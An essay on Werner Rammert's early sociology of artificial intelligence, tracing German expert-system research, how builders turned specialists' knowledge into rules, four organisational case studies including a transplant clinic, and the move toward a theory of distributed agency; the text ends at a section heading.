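# Werner Rammert's early sociology of artificial intelligence: from expert systems to distributed agency

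## Expert systems, German sociology and the 1995 volume

Werner Rammert is a German sociologist of technology who led research at the Free University of Berlin in the early 1990s and later worked at the Technical University of Berlin. From about 1990, he and a small group of colleagues studied artificial intelligence (AI) much as other sociologists had studied the diesel engine, the typewriter or the telephone, as a technology that particular people build, argue over, pay for and use. This was unusual at a time when AI was mostly discussed by philosophers and computer scientists, who mainly debated whether a machine could think. Rammert's work on AI began with a short article in 1990, continued with an edited volume in 1995 and a book of case studies in 1998, and led to a general theory that people, machines and programs carry out many actions jointly.

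The AI that German companies and ministries cared about in those years was largely the AI of expert systems. An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from facts and rules which its builders have obtained from human specialists and written down by hand. An invented example with two rules is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a plant specialist has given the builders the following advice for tomato growers:

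- Rule 1: If the older leaves turn yellow while their veins stay green, then the plant lacks magnesium.
- Rule 2: If the plant lacks magnesium and the soil is acidic, then spread dolomitic lime.

A grower types in two facts: the older leaves are yellow with green veins, and the soil is acidic. The program compares these facts with the "if" part of each rule. Rule 1 applies, so the program adds to its list the fact that the plant lacks magnesium. With that fact added, both conditions of rule 2 hold when the program goes through the rules again, and it prints the advice to spread lime. If the grower wants reasons, the program can display the two rules in the order it used them, a feature developers called the explanation component. The part of the program that does the comparing contains nothing about tomatoes, so software companies could sell it separately as an empty "shell", to be filled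 with rules about loans or engine faults.

Nacke's *Expertensysteme*, an introduction that notes agriculture's growing interest in expert systems, describes their purpose as reproducing the abilities of highly specialised experts so that more users can draw on them. The programs were meant to hold heuristic knowledge, the rules of thumb of an experienced practitioner, as well as textbook facts. They had obvious commercial appeal because an employer could still use a specialist's knowledge after the specialist had gone home or retired.

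### Boom and disappointment in West Germany

German AI began as an academic niche, and only about thirty scientists attended its first organised meeting, in Bonn in February 1975. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2022), in *Soziale Dynamik der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, dates the change to the autumn of 1980, when the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, the "father" of expert systems, spoke at the annual conference of the German computer science society. Feigenbaum presented concrete applications, such as finding faults in technical equipment, and predicted that the approach would have great economic importance. Two years later Japan started its "Fifth Generation" programme, which aimed to develop computers that people could talk to in ordinary language within ten years. Other governments saw this as the start of a race. The West German government responded with a funding programme for information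 technology that favoured AI and related subjects. The European Commission's ESPRIT programme followed in 1984, with a budget of 750 million ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) over five years. Kaiserslautern appointed the first German professor of AI in 1983, IBM opened an institute for knowledge-based systems in 1985, and in 1988 the federal research ministry prompted the founding of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), with large companies as partners.

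Hirsch-Kreinsen explains this surge by what he calls a technology promise, a story about future uses that is general enough to attract many parties and plausible enough, given the state of research, for them to commit money. On this account, the promise has to come before practical experience because its function is to bring together the people who might later gain that experience. Frederichs and Rader (1993), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Härtetest der kommerziellen Praxis*, had described the same sequence when it was still recent. Politicians declared AI a key technology and gave expert systems public standing, although hardly anyone had practical experience with them. Large firms experimented with the systems, and entrepreneurs founded companies to build them on commission.

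The Bundestag, the West German parliament, had set up a commission of inquiry on technology assessment, the practice of judging a technology's consequences early enough for politicians to act on them. The commission picked expert systems in production and medicine as one of its test cases and ordered a series of studies.

By then the market was already failing to develop. Expert systems spread slowly in the 1980s. According to Hirsch-Kreinsen, potential customers waited because the systems were complex and took a great deal of effort to introduce, and because it was unclear whether they would pay for themselves. Towards the end of the decade companies reduced their support for the AI institutes and cut their own development staff. In the first half of the 1990s the German job market for computer scientists almost collapsed for a time. The research institutes survived, and academic work continued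 with more modest aims.

Frederichs and Rader, of the systems analysis department at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, had planned to study expert systems in everyday use. They gave up the plan because they found few such systems, and because many of the users they did find still regarded theirs as a provisional experiment (an observation that, they admit, may not be representative). They interviewed commercial developers instead, who were consistently optimistic. Frederichs and Rader's explanation for the contrast is that customers benefited from the software house's services during and after development as well as from the finished program. That benefit was real but diffuse, and a manager would have found it harder to defend than the achievements that enthusiasts had publicly advertised.

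The developers had also been changing what they sold. They connected their systems to conventional data processing, moved away from using rules alone, used ready-made shells less often and frequently left out the explanation component, which people in the field had once considered indispensable. This made technology assessment difficult, because Parliament had asked about the consequences of a technology that had few settled users and that its makers were still changing. As Frederichs and Rader point out, most of the assessments were based on hardly any concrete experience.

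### From effects to origins

Rammert's starting point suited this situation rather well. He was one of the main advocates of technology genesis research (*Technikgeneseforschung*), the study of how social choices shape a technology while people are still inventing and developing it. Schlese (1995), who worked on Rammert's expert-system project, sets out the approach in *Technikgeneseforschung als Technikfolgenabschätzung*. Genesis researchers asked how a technology came to have its form when it could have had another. They portrayed research on effects as taking the technology as given, assuming that it develops by a logic of its own, and examining what it will do to people.

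Someone studying the tomato program's effects would ask whether growers who rely on it lose their ability to recognize a sick plant. Someone studying its genesis would ask who chose the specialist, why the advice is to buy lime rather than plant something else, and whether the growers had any say.

This argument rests on a claim about what it means for a technology to work. Schlese says, roughly, that an application has a chance to stabilise once it no longer meets physical, psychological or social resistance. Everything else about its form could have turned out differently. A program that computes correctly but that nobody in the office will use has not yet met this condition. It also follows that a technology is never quite finished, since every new group of users has to make it their own and may change it in doing so. Whether something counts as an origin or an effect then depends on when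 one looks, because an unplanned use is a consequence of the old design and may be the beginning of the next.

Rammert argued for the programme in essays that he collected in 1993 under the title *Technik aus soziologischer Perspektive* ("Technology from a Sociological Perspective"). One of them is openly a plea, and its subtitle describes a move from the consequences of technology to the social dynamics of its development. He was arguing against technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts. Schlese, though sympathetic, thinks that the genesis researchers stylised their opponents' views in their polemics. He also mentions that they had a practical motive, since they needed allies to get money for empirical work. The technology assessors they courted did not welcome the interference.

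Schlese's more serious criticism is that the programme contradicts itself. If social choices keep the development of a technology open, nobody can forecast it, yet the genesis researchers wanted to forecast and influence at least parts of it. Schlese examines three ways out and finds them all inadequate. Some researchers looked to the *Leitbild*, a guiding vision that designers share, but a vision works only as long as the designers believe in it, and outsiders cannot control what they believe. Others spoke of channels along which technical progress runs, but these depend on so many social factors that they cannot explain any concrete case. The third way was to bring the affected groups together to discuss a design, but what discussion can achieve is limited. These objections are serious for somebody who has to advise a parliament, but much less so for a researcher who wants to explain how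 one system in one organisation came to look as it does. Rammert's next project worked on that smaller scale.

The project ran from January 1990 to December 1992 under Rammert and Rüdiger Weingarten, with Schlese and Josef Wehner as researchers, at the Free University of Berlin and the linguistics faculty in Bielefeld. Its title, "Construction and Use of Expert Systems: Consequences for Knowledge, Communication and Organisation", kept the question of consequences but put the building of the systems first. The group followed four expert-system projects from the inside. In 1990 Rammert also took his case to AI researchers in their own journal, *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The title of his five-page article, *Technikgenese und der Einsatz von Expertensystemen aus sozialwissenschaftlicher Sicht*, joins the genesis of technology to the deployment of expert systems "from a social-science point of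 view". The pairing is important because a sociologist who arrived only at deployment would find a finished program and be limited to studying its effects.

Rammert already had some evidence that a technology is still taking shape after it leaves the factory. In the 1980s he had directed a study of how people used computers at home, published as a book in 1991. Researchers then tended to study young men, but Rammert's group deliberately chose a contrasting sample of women and men, younger and older. By his later account, manufacturers did not yet know what a home computer was good for, and users had to find out. They filed recipes and catalogued stamps. A pigeon-racing club analysed flight times, band members used the computer to practise separately and then fit their parts together, and a feminist group critical of the medical profession used it to build a movement. Manufacturers and developers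 had not foreseen these uses and, by Rammert's account, adopted some of them.

Users in this sense helped to design the home computer. But according to Rammert, their influence is greatest while a technology is being introduced and shrinks as habits, institutions and the technology itself become fixed. Expert systems were still at that early stage around 1990, but they were a harder case for user influence, because a hobbyist can do as he likes with his own machine, whereas a clerk or a maintenance worker faces a system that an employer has ordered. The findings about hobbyists therefore gave Rammert a reason to look for user influence in organisations, but he could not infer from them how much he would find.

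### The volume of 1995

In 1990 Rammert had also edited *Computerwelten – Alltagswelten*, a collection on computers in everyday life. Its subtitle was still a question about effects, namely how the computer changes social reality. Not all the contributors kept to that question. Joerges (1990), in *Computer und andere Dinge*, urged sociologists to compare computers with other things. Meanwhile, contact between sociology and computer science was increasing. In June 1992 the technology assessment journal TATuP carried an item on a conference on the two fields, *Tagung "Soziologie – Informatik – Künstliche Intelligenz"* (1992).

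Campus published Rammert's edited volume *Soziologie und künstliche Intelligenz* in Frankfurt and New York in 1995. Subtitled "Products and Problems of a High Technology", it is a 396-page collection of essays. The German National Library has put only the table of contents online, and the strongest public evidence of the book's position is its framing and how colleagues used it. TATuP published a two-page review, *Werner Rammert (Hg.): Soziologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (1996), so the book had reached professional technology assessors within about a year.

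The subtitle presents AI as something that industry makes and governments pay for. "High technology" has a fairly definite meaning in innovation research. Hirsch-Kreinsen notes that a newly created high-technology field is marked by a loose alliance of science, research policy and private companies. German AI formed such an alliance in the 1980s, but it later fell apart. "Products" draws attention to what leaves the laboratory and has to find a buyer. A German reader in 1995 would probably have thought first of expert systems, and could easily have named problems with them.

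In *Sozionik*, Malsch, Florian and colleagues (1996) cite Rammert's own chapter, "Soziologische Zugänge zur künstlichen Intelligenz" ("Sociological Approaches to Artificial Intelligence"), for the observation that sociologists and AI researchers had become more willing to work together. They attribute this to mutual frustration. System builders had borrowed interview methods from social research without the concepts behind them and got poor results, while sociologists who tried to build an expert system on their own with a "layman-friendly" shell did no better.

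The older debate about AI was about the mind. Classical AI treated thinking as a kind of symbol processing that a suitable program could in principle reproduce. Supporters of "strong" AI regarded the match between program and mind as a fact, while supporters of "weak" AI wanted programs only as tools for studying thought. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle attacked the foundations of AI, Dreyfus from phenomenology (the study of experience as people live it) and Searle from the philosophy of language. According to Malsch and colleagues, the debate was not settled but grew quieter. Many AI researchers carried on with their work, while the computer model of the mind gradually came to be treated as a metaphor. Rammert later remarked that sociologists who did fieldwork had taken little part in the debate.

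According to Malsch and colleagues, sociologists of technology customarily stay neutral towards the declared intentions of inventors and manufacturers, and examine how people produce a technology, how they use it and what it actually does. A sociologist can therefore study whether the grower follows the tomato program's advice, and who answers for a ruined crop, without deciding whether the program understands tomatoes. The developers whom Frederichs and Rader interviewed had become similarly indifferent for commercial reasons, and human intelligence mattered less and less to them as a yardstick.

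The philosophers' criticism still matters, because it predicted that the builders of such systems would run into difficulties. Frederichs and Rader asked, among other things, whether those difficulties had arisen and how the builders had got round them. Answering that requires interviews and observation rather than argument about the nature of mind.

The British sociologist Steve Woolgar had claimed AI as a subject for sociology ten years before the 1995 volume, and more radically than Rammert did. In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?*, Woolgar (1985) surveyed discussions of AI and expert systems and found a restricted view of what sociologists were competent to study, a good deal of rhetoric about progress, and wide disagreement about how far the technology had advanced. The discussions depended on a few fixed oppositions and on the elastic meanings of words like "intelligence" and "expertise".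 Woolgar considered several ways sociology might relate to AI, and thought one of the more important was to use AI to re-examine sociology's central axiom that there is something distinctively "social" about human behaviour.

This is a more demanding task for sociology than technology genesis research. One can study how builders, specialists and managers negotiate over a program without questioning the axiom, because only the humans negotiate. Sociologists taking either approach do not accept that a system is "intelligent" just because its sellers say so, but Woolgar wanted to investigate the boundary between humans and machines, while Rammert's group began with expert systems under construction. Rammert took up the boundary only later, through socionics, a German research programme that used sociological concepts to design systems of cooperating programs.

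## How specialists' knowledge was turned into programs

Rammert's group followed four expert systems in very different workplaces. One large industrial company was developing a system for its maintenance workers, and another wanted one for sales staff who put together complicated products. An insurance group intended its system for clerks, and a heart transplant clinic was building one with its surgeons. Rammert later said that the systems were meant to keep the specialists' knowledge available, but also to make the organisations less dependent on the specialists. Once an organisation had permanently acquired their knowledge, it could weaken their bargaining position or eventually replace them.

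The sociologists both helped with the development work and observed it. They also analysed the interview protocols, the written records of the sessions in which the builders questioned the specialists. With such records, a researcher can follow a statement from the specialist's first wording to the one the builders accepted. But because the sociologists took part, nobody can say how the builders would have behaved without them present. Rammert, Schlese, Wehner and Weingarten published the results in 1998 as *Wissensmaschinen* ("Knowledge Machines"), with the subtitle *Zur Konstruktion eines technischen Mediums – Das Beispiel Expertensysteme* ("On the Construction of a Technical Medium: The Example of Expert Systems").

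The Karlsruhe survey of commercial developers is a useful comparison because it examined more projects less closely. In 1989 and 1990, Frederichs and Rader interviewed sixteen people at nine software houses and consultancies, one industrial company and two university groups. They picked the companies from a trade directory, partly by which ones they could reach on the same trip. Each interview lasted about two hours. They did not tape the interviews, so that people would talk more freely, and wrote up their notes together immediately afterwards. Most of the companies had completed no more than four projects. All of them had something to sell, and Frederichs and Rader cite Rammert's warning that experts with a stake in a new market tend to be optimistic about it.

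### From the idea of AI to a working program

Building a system began with one or another AI paradigm, a general picture of what intelligence is and how a machine might reproduce it. Rammert's group found that the paradigm motivated the builders and that they used it to justify their way of working, but that little of it was left once they had put the system into practice. Many people at the time assumed that the paradigm determined what the application would look like. The philosophical critics of AI reinforced this assumption because they too concentrated on the ideas.

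The Karlsruhe developers were indifferent to human intelligence as a standard, which supports the same conclusion, although one of them still believed in simulating it and in artificial beings. Another remarked that projects often started as visions and became a struggle with mundane details. If that is right, a philosopher who refutes a paradigm has not yet shown much about the systems people build in its name.

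Customers influenced the content at this stage more than AI theory did. They usually specified the domain, the field of knowledge that the system was to cover. Nearly all the developers then thought it necessary to narrow the domain, and several agreed with the customer in advance on a part that looked accessible. This excluded the rest of the domain before anyone had questioned a specialist.

The next step was knowledge acquisition, in which system builders questioned specialists to obtain facts and rules. The customer generally chose the specialists, often by who had time and sometimes by rank. A supervisor might therefore speak for the clerks who did the daily work. One developer was convinced that the subordinates had the knowledge he needed, while another had met supervisors who did know more. The builders chose how to question the specialists, and most decided on a method session by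 session. One described his equipment as paper, pencil and recorder.

In Rammert's view, the builders treated knowledge like a raw material that they only had to dig up. In *Nicht-explizites Wissen in Soziologie und Sozionik* (2000), an overview of research on knowledge that people do not spell out, Rammert explained that this was a poor method because standard interviews cannot capture what a person is unable to say. He recommended watching people at work, filming them, having them comment on a task while they do it, or learning the practice oneself. At least one of the Karlsruhe developers had reached a similar conclusion and spent about 60 per cent of his knowledge-acquisition time on observation.

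Specialists also disagreed with one another. Developers usually brought them together to work out a common position, but in two cases a dominant expert made the final decision. One company sent two opposing experts away for a week to sort out their differences, and they came back with new insights. A rule settled in this way contains no record of the disagreement. One of the university groups, which was building systems for environmental questions, instead recorded every relevant opinion with its source and let the user choose. This was practicable because the users were themselves highly qualified.

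Next, the builders turned the answers into rules. At the transplant clinic they had to establish which medical signs made an operation urgent, which suggested that the patient's body would tolerate the new heart, and which personal circumstances made lasting success more likely. They wanted an objective basis for deciding the order in which patients were operated on. But the surgeons often gave ambivalent answers, for good reasons based on experience. In an invented example, a surgeon might say that age "can" count against a transplant, to allow for an unusually fit older patient. A builder writing a rule would ask at what age it starts to count, and by how much.

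According to Rammert, the surgeons eventually had to commit to one unambiguous version, against their inclination, because the computer scientists insisted on it for reasons of programming logic. He calls this an asymmetric process of translation. The surgeons knew far more about transplants, but the computer scientists could use only statements they could formalise, so they imposed their frame on the conversation. This gave them the decisive *Gestaltungsmacht* (power to shape), Rammert's term for the ability of a person, group or structure to determine a technology's form.

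The Karlsruhe material suggests that the translation was less one-sided in some places than in others. Builders there usually drafted a model, discussed it with the specialist, tried it out on cases and revised it. Specialists could therefore correct mistakes, but only within the builder's format. Some specialists were already used to that format, and one developer complained that those with computer experience were hard to wean off thinking in flowcharts and BASIC, a simple programming language. The organisations also limited the builders' power, because they decided what became of a finished system, and most of the four systems failed there.

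The last step was to build the program. According to Rammert's summary of the 1998 findings, the builders constructed a formal model in which they adopted some of the specialists' rules, redefined others and added new ones of their own. He describes this as "disembedding", meaning that the builders took a practice out of the setting in which people carried it out. The resulting program consisted only partly of the surgeons' knowledge.

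### Why Polanyi thought full formalisation defeats itself

Long before anyone built an expert system, Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, had given a reason to doubt that more sessions and better questions would have brought out everything the specialists knew. He developed the idea of tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words or rules. He was opposing both the faith in science of Soviet Marxism and Western scientists who thought that strictly explicit operations were enough to justify their results.

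Rammert reconstructs the argument from Polanyi's example of recognising a face. We recognise a person at once but cannot list the features we recognise them by. We register those features only in passing, while attending to the whole face. Someone who concentrates on each feature separately loses sight of the face. A complete list of details therefore cannot replace the act of putting them together. Polanyi concluded that an attempt to formalise all knowledge and exclude every tacit element would be self-defeating.

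A second reason comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Any procedure for making knowledge explicit itself requires knowledge that nobody has made explicit. For example, the first rule of the tomato program applies if the older leaves are yellow while their veins stay green. The grower has to judge which leaves count as older and how pale a leaf must be to count as yellow. The builder can add a colour chart, but then the grower needs to know what light to view it in, and any further rule would also need someone who knows how to apply it.

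The sociologist Harold Garfinkel provoked something similar in everyday conversation. He had interviewers press people to explain the obvious words in their answers, and then to explain the explanations. People became desperate or angry because they knew what they meant but could not keep putting it into words. A specialist in a long acquisition session was in a comparable position, although the session was meant to produce a program.

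Rammert quotes the social theorist Stephen Turner, who dismissed the term "tacit knowledge" as a "catchall for that which we do not yet understand". The objection has some force. Rammert grants that people can make a good deal of tacit knowledge explicit, and says that formalisation begins to do more harm than good beyond a certain limit. But he says theory cannot specify that limit, so a project manager could not have used his account to predict a failure.

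A study by the British sociologist Harry Collins, however, provides evidence that tacit knowledge is real. Collins studied British laboratories that tried to copy a new type of laser, the TEA laser. They succeeded only when someone who had spent considerable time with the developers of the first one took part, so written accounts were evidently not enough, even for physicists.

Polanyi's argument about tacit knowledge only partly explains what was lost in the case of the surgeons. Some of what they knew was probably tacit in his sense and never came up in the interviews. But the surgeons also said that a criterion sometimes matters and sometimes does not. The builders had these ambivalent statements on record and lost them because the format of the program's rules could not express them, so a different format might have kept them.

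### The developers' retreat from rules

While Rammert's group was doing its research, commercial developers were moving away from using rules alone. "The rule swamp doesn't work," one of them told Frederichs and Rader. Nearly all the developers used structured models, in which the program also holds a description of the objects in the domain and the relations between them. A tomato program built this way would contain an entry for dolomitic lime, with its magnesium content and its effect on acidic soil, and would not need a separate rule for every situation.

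The developers had also given up the aim of copying the specialist, and when asked, they all said that their systems did not reproduce exactly how an expert solved a problem. Most described their systems as functional equivalents, models that reach a comparable result in a different way. Some thought the different way could be better. One developer, who had watched a specialist consider twenty parameters, believed five would have been enough. Frederichs and Rader saw a risk in departing from the specialist's procedure, because years of practice may have adapted it to circumstances that an analyst does not notice. Two respondents independently estimated that their programs agreed with the experts in about 80 per cent of cases. Developers gave an incomplete model as one reason for the remaining differences.

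When Frederichs and Rader asked about knowledge that could not be captured, several respondents did not understand the question. Others said the problem had never come up because they accepted only commissions they could carry out with their existing methods. One explained that anyone who ran into such limits had promised too much. The developers' finished projects therefore do not refute Polanyi. They contain little evidence of knowledge that could not be captured, partly because the developers had turned down work in which they expected to encounter it.

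Both studies thus found that the program was constructed rather than copied from specialists' knowledge. The commercial developers regarded this as ordinary engineering, but Rammert's group wanted to know who constructed the program and whether the people whose knowledge was involved could refuse.

### Learning from examples

The systems described so far used rules that people wrote down. Most of today's AI models learn from examples instead, so no specialist has to state a rule. Developers show a neural network many cases, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs fit them. Telephones can now recognise their owners' faces, and recognising a face was Polanyi's own example of something people can do without being able to say how.

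This is a serious objection to any claim that tacit knowledge prevents mechanisation, but it does not apply to everyone who took the idea of tacit knowledge seriously. By 1999 Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch had argued that tacit knowledge is not in itself an obstacle to mechanisation. In Rammert's account of their book, a machine can spray-paint chairs by imitating a skilled worker's movements, even though the worker cannot state all the rules. They argued that machines could not take over actions that people keep adapting to new social situations. They thought a machine could in principle ride a bicycle, but not in traffic, because encounters with other road users keep producing new situations. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, so at least this example now looks wrong.

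Training on examples was already under discussion when the Karlsruhe interviews took place, and some of the companies were developing neural network applications. Frederichs and Rader pointed out that such a network can form structures only within the architecture its designer has given it. They added that nobody can trace the network's representation of knowledge analytically, so one can judge whether that representation is adequate only by observing what the network does.

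The problem of the surgeons' ambivalence is only partly solved. Unlike the old rule format, a present-day language model can take in the sentence that age "can" count against a transplant and give an equally guarded answer. But the clinic wanted the operations put in order, which meant ranking the patients. If it trained a network on past decisions, the surgeons would not have to answer questions about rules, but somebody would still have to choose which decisions were good enough to learn from and what to record about each patient. Considerations that the surgeons had weighed in conversation but never entered in a file would be missing from the examples, as they had been from the rules.

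The power to shape would then lie less with the person who writes the rules and more with the people who select and label the data. Rammert later compared the frame that the computer scientists had imposed on the surgeons with Facebook's "Like" button. He would have wanted at least a "Dislike" button, or better, a five-point scale. A model trained on such clicks learns from reactions that the button's designers have already simplified. Surgeons could also read the rules of the hand-written system and object to those they disagreed with, but a trained network contains no list of rules to read, so they have to look for disagreements in its answers to particular cases.

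## What four organisations did with their expert systems

Rammert calls the organisations that ordered the systems *Verwender*, those who put a technology to use, and says they ultimately determine whether it succeeds. Three of the four systems in his group's project failed. He described the outcomes in 2018, more than 25 years after the fieldwork, and may well have simplified them.

### A configurator that printed invoices

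One of the large industrial companies wanted a program to configure some 700 car parts, which means choosing parts that work together and suit the customer. In an invented example, a customer who orders a towbar may also need stronger rear springs, which the manufacturer does not offer with the sports chassis. With 700 parts, the builders have to find out which of 244,650 possible pairs conflict. The company intended the program to advise its sales staff and help with production planning.

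According to Rammert, the program failed as an adviser, and the staff ended up using it only to print consultation results and produce invoices. He gives no specific reason for this failure, but says that the failed systems in general disappointed people because they performed poorly after such large claims.

Experience elsewhere suggests two possibilities. One is that the system became hard to maintain, since every new part may bring new conflicts. Frederichs and Rader mention that XCON, the configurator of the American computer manufacturer Digital Equipment, had been called an "unmaintainable dinosaur". The other is that the staff no longer needed the advice. In the car industry, a system restricted to a narrow and stable field had become superfluous because its users soon learned what it would answer. However, none of the developers Frederichs and Rader interviewed had seen this happen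 in their own projects.

### The transplant clinic's waiting list

Donor hearts are scarce, so any rule in the transplant clinic's program that moved one patient up the list moved another down. The surgeons did not know how to weight the medical signs against one another. Rammert also mentions age, health behaviour and competition from neighbouring clinics. Another question was whether a member of the Bundestag could go first. Nobody could say clearly how much each of these factors should count.

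The weights can determine which patient goes first, as an invented example shows. Patient A scores 8 out of 10 for urgency and 4 for the prospect of long survival, while patient B scores 5 and 8. If both criteria count equally, B goes first with 13 points to A's 12. If urgency counts one and a half times as much, A goes first with 16 points to B's 15.5. A overtakes B once the weight for urgency exceeds four thirds. The surgeons can't determine by medical measurement whether the right weight is 1.2 or 1.5, because the choice depends on how much they value rescuing the sickest patient compared with getting the most years from a heart.

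Before the program, the clinic kept its patients on cards in a box, and somebody changed the order by moving a card. The surgeons only had to agree about the patients they were considering, and could give age more weight one week and less the next if the cases seemed to call for it. Rammert says they followed implicit rules of fairness, which they negotiated as each situation arose. He thinks this worked better than the program. But he also says patients could not see how it worked, and he gives no figures on waiting times or survival, so it is hard to judge whether the card index was fair to them.

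The program needed a general rule for every criterion, so the surgeons had already had to give up their ambivalent wording. Rammert's example of a rule that nobody could accept is one that moves members of parliament up five places. He does not say that the clinic had ever favoured politicians. With a card index, a surgeon could have argued for favouring a politician in one case, and colleagues could have agreed or refused without committing themselves in later cases. A written rule would have applied to every politician and every patient they overtook. It would also have stated openly that holding office can outweigh medical need, and the clinic would have had to defend that to patients and the public.

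Rammert gives two reasons for the failure at the clinic. He says that the criteria could not be clearly ranked, which is a difficulty of judgement, and that the clinic was not *allowed* to formulate its rules so clearly. The second reason has little to do with tacit knowledge. The obstacle was that people would read a rule such as "members of parliament move up five places", which is easy to write down and program.

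The program remained in use as a personal assistant to a surgeon who had helped to develop it. He used it to check his own decisions for gaps or mistakes. This did not require his colleagues to agree on the weights, and he could ignore any answer he thought wrong. The commercial developers in the Karlsruhe survey often defended their products in a similar way, saying that they meant to support experts, not replace them. Frederichs and Rader point out that this leaves the expert responsible for whatever the program cannot handle. One developer also told them that experts usually stop checking a program's results after a while because the results look plausible. The surgeon ran less of this risk because he was using the program to check his own decisions.

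### Clerks and maintenance workers

Only the insurance group's system succeeded. Rammert explains that management was clearly more powerful than the clerks and could therefore use the system for rationalisation, which in German industry usually means getting the same work done with less labour. When he says that the users decide a system's fate, he means whoever controls its use in the organisation, which in this case was management rather than the clerks who operated the program.

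The developers interviewed in Karlsruhe said that employees were usually under at least some pressure to use a system, often because the employer wanted consistent results. Less qualified staff had no real choice, since they were not competent to make the decisions themselves. In one case employees did not have to use the program but still had to follow the procedure it modelled. Two developers warned that forcing people to work with a program did not help.

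Rammert says that the company with the maintenance system rejected it because its workforce was a strongly organised opposing power. This was a large company with codetermination, the German arrangement that gives employees' representatives a say in company decisions. Works councils, which employees elect, have a legal right to be involved when an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

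The workers' motive was understandable, since the systems were supposed to make organisations less dependent on their specialists. One of the developers told Frederichs and Rader that he expected a similar conflict. Machine operators could in principle use a diagnosis program to find faults themselves, but the emergency repair teams insisted on a strict division of tasks. If operators took over even the easy repairs, the company would need fewer people in the repair teams.

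### How much power explains

The insurer's system stayed in use under a strong management, and the maintenance system was dropped where the workforce was strong. Power may explain both outcomes, but so may the difference in tasks. Much of an insurance clerk's work already follows written conditions and tariffs, whereas a maintenance worker has to find out what is wrong with a machine, partly by looking and listening. The insurer's program may simply have had the easier task. Separating the effect of power from that of technical quality would require a good system that a strong workforce rejected and a poor one that a strong management kept in use. The four cases do not provide this comparison, because each involved a different task.

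The reasoning may also be circular. If a system counts as successful because people use it, and management can order them to use it, it is unsurprising that powerful managements have successful systems. Rammert judged that the insurer's program succeeded as an instrument of rationalisation, but we can't tell from this whether its advice was good or whether customers received better decisions.

A group at the University of Dortmund, funded by the federal research ministry, studied a larger number of industrial systems, covering configuration, maintenance, production planning and the chemical industry. *Expertensysteme in der Abseitsfalle?* ("Expert systems in the offside trap?") (Malsch, Bachmann and colleagues, 1993) presented case studies. *Success and failure of expert systems in different fields of industrial application* (Bachmann, Malsch and Ziegler, 1993) drew mainly on 56 interviews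 about 22 systems and described "trip wires" that can endanger a project.

An interim report from Dortmund, which Frederichs and Rader quote, covers 14 systems in industrial use and classes eight as failures, including all five diagnosis systems. Only three of the other nine had failed. If the eight failures had been spread at random, they would have included all five diagnosis systems only about once in 36 times. This suggests that the type of task matters, though the sample is small and the pattern was noticed only afterwards. If Rammert's maintenance system was also meant to diagnose faults, the type of task offers another explanation for its failure, and the system might well have failed even in a company without a strong works council.

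The Dortmund result is not conclusive evidence against Rammert, though. A developer in the Karlsruhe survey said that technical diagnosis systems had become relatively reliable, and Frederichs and Rader do not explain how this fits with five failures out of five. Both could be true if the programs found the faults but the repair teams kept the programs out of the workshop, as one would expect from Rammert's explanation. Malsch and colleagues, writing about socionics in 1996, cited the Dortmund book for the view that sociologists could help to fit a system into a company's routines and lines of communication. The Dortmund researchers evidently thought that a poor fit with these was part of the problem.

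Other evidence points to technical weakness. In *Expertensysteme und Beschäftigung*, Dostal (1993) reviewed the effects of expert systems on employment for the research institute of the German federal employment agency. He found that AI could not yet take over whole human tasks and that developers achieved their aims only partly and with considerable delay, so the effects on jobs were marginal. The maintenance workers may therefore have overestimated the threat, although they could not have known this when they had to decide. Rammert also mentions poor performance, so his account does not depend on power alone.

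Organisations abandoned other kinds of software too. Frederichs and Rader cite an American survey in which 75 per cent of system developments were never completed or never used. They are wary of such figures, because they traced another widely quoted set of percentages back to only nine projects. But if ordinary software failed anywhere near as often, the failure of three of the four expert systems needs no explanation specific to AI.

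*Contrasting successful and unsuccessful Expert Systems* compares applications in manufacturing scheduling, customer support, engineering design and commercial lending. Discussions with the developers yielded six factors that distinguished the more successful ones. One of them, commitment to putting the system into practice, is close to what Rammert means by power. Others are more mundane, such as demonstrable benefits, enough resources for development and a quick response to users' requests. Strong management can supply commitment and money, but it cannot guarantee demonstrable benefits. Rammert's claim is probably most defensible if it means that power can keep a mediocre system in use or a decent one out, though this does less to explain why the configurator gave poor advice.

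### Organ allocation by points

Rammert concluded from the transplant case that formal systems in general cannot mix such criteria and weight them as each situation requires. In his view, the people involved have to negotiate and find compromises.

Formal scores now rank transplant patients. France has used one for hearts since 2018, and the United States introduced a composite score for lungs in March 2023. The American score has a maximum of 100 points. A patient can receive up to 25 points for the risk of dying without a transplant and up to 25 for the likelihood of surviving five years after one. Up to 15 go to patients whose blood type, immune system or height makes a suitable lung hard to find, and up to 10 depend on how easily the organ can reach the patient. Patients under 18 receive 20 points, and those who previously donated an organ receive 5.

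This refutes the strong form of the claim. A written rule can combine urgency, prospects and fairness, and hospitals can follow it. The score even adds a bonus for former donors, although having donated has no bearing on medical need. People evidently accept this published bonus but would not accept one for members of parliament. Since a computer can add either, the difference lies in whether the public finds the reason convincing. In Germany, a bonus for politicians would now also conflict with the transplant law of 1997, which requires allocation by medical criteria, above all urgency and the prospect of success.

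Rammert was right, however, that somebody has to negotiate the weights. The American transplant network asked patients, professionals and members of the public to compare the competing goals in pairs. A committee then used the answers, together with simulations of who would receive a lung, to set the points. About six months after the score took effect, the network changed the points for blood type because patients with type O were receiving fewer transplants than before. Doctors who think the score is wrong for a particular patient can ask a review board for an exception, so some bargaining over individual cases remains. But the surgeons of a single clinic no longer bargain among themselves, and outsiders can read the general rule and object to it.

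Doctors can still influence the order through the data they report. Since 2006, Germany has allocated livers using a score based on laboratory values, and doctors can no longer rearrange the waiting list by hand. In 2012 it emerged that doctors at several German transplant centres had reported false information, including dialysis that had never taken place. Dialysis raises the score, so their patients moved up the list.

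## From expert systems to distributed agency

When Rammert described the four expert systems, he divided the power to shape them among builders, specialists, managers and workers, who negotiated and fought over the programs. A decade after the fieldwork, he counted programs among the participants. In *Technik in Aktion* ("Technology in Action"), Rammert (2003) argued that people, machines and programs carry out many actions jointly, so one cannot credit such an action to any of them alone. He called this *verteiltes Handeln*, or distributed agency.

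### From one program to many

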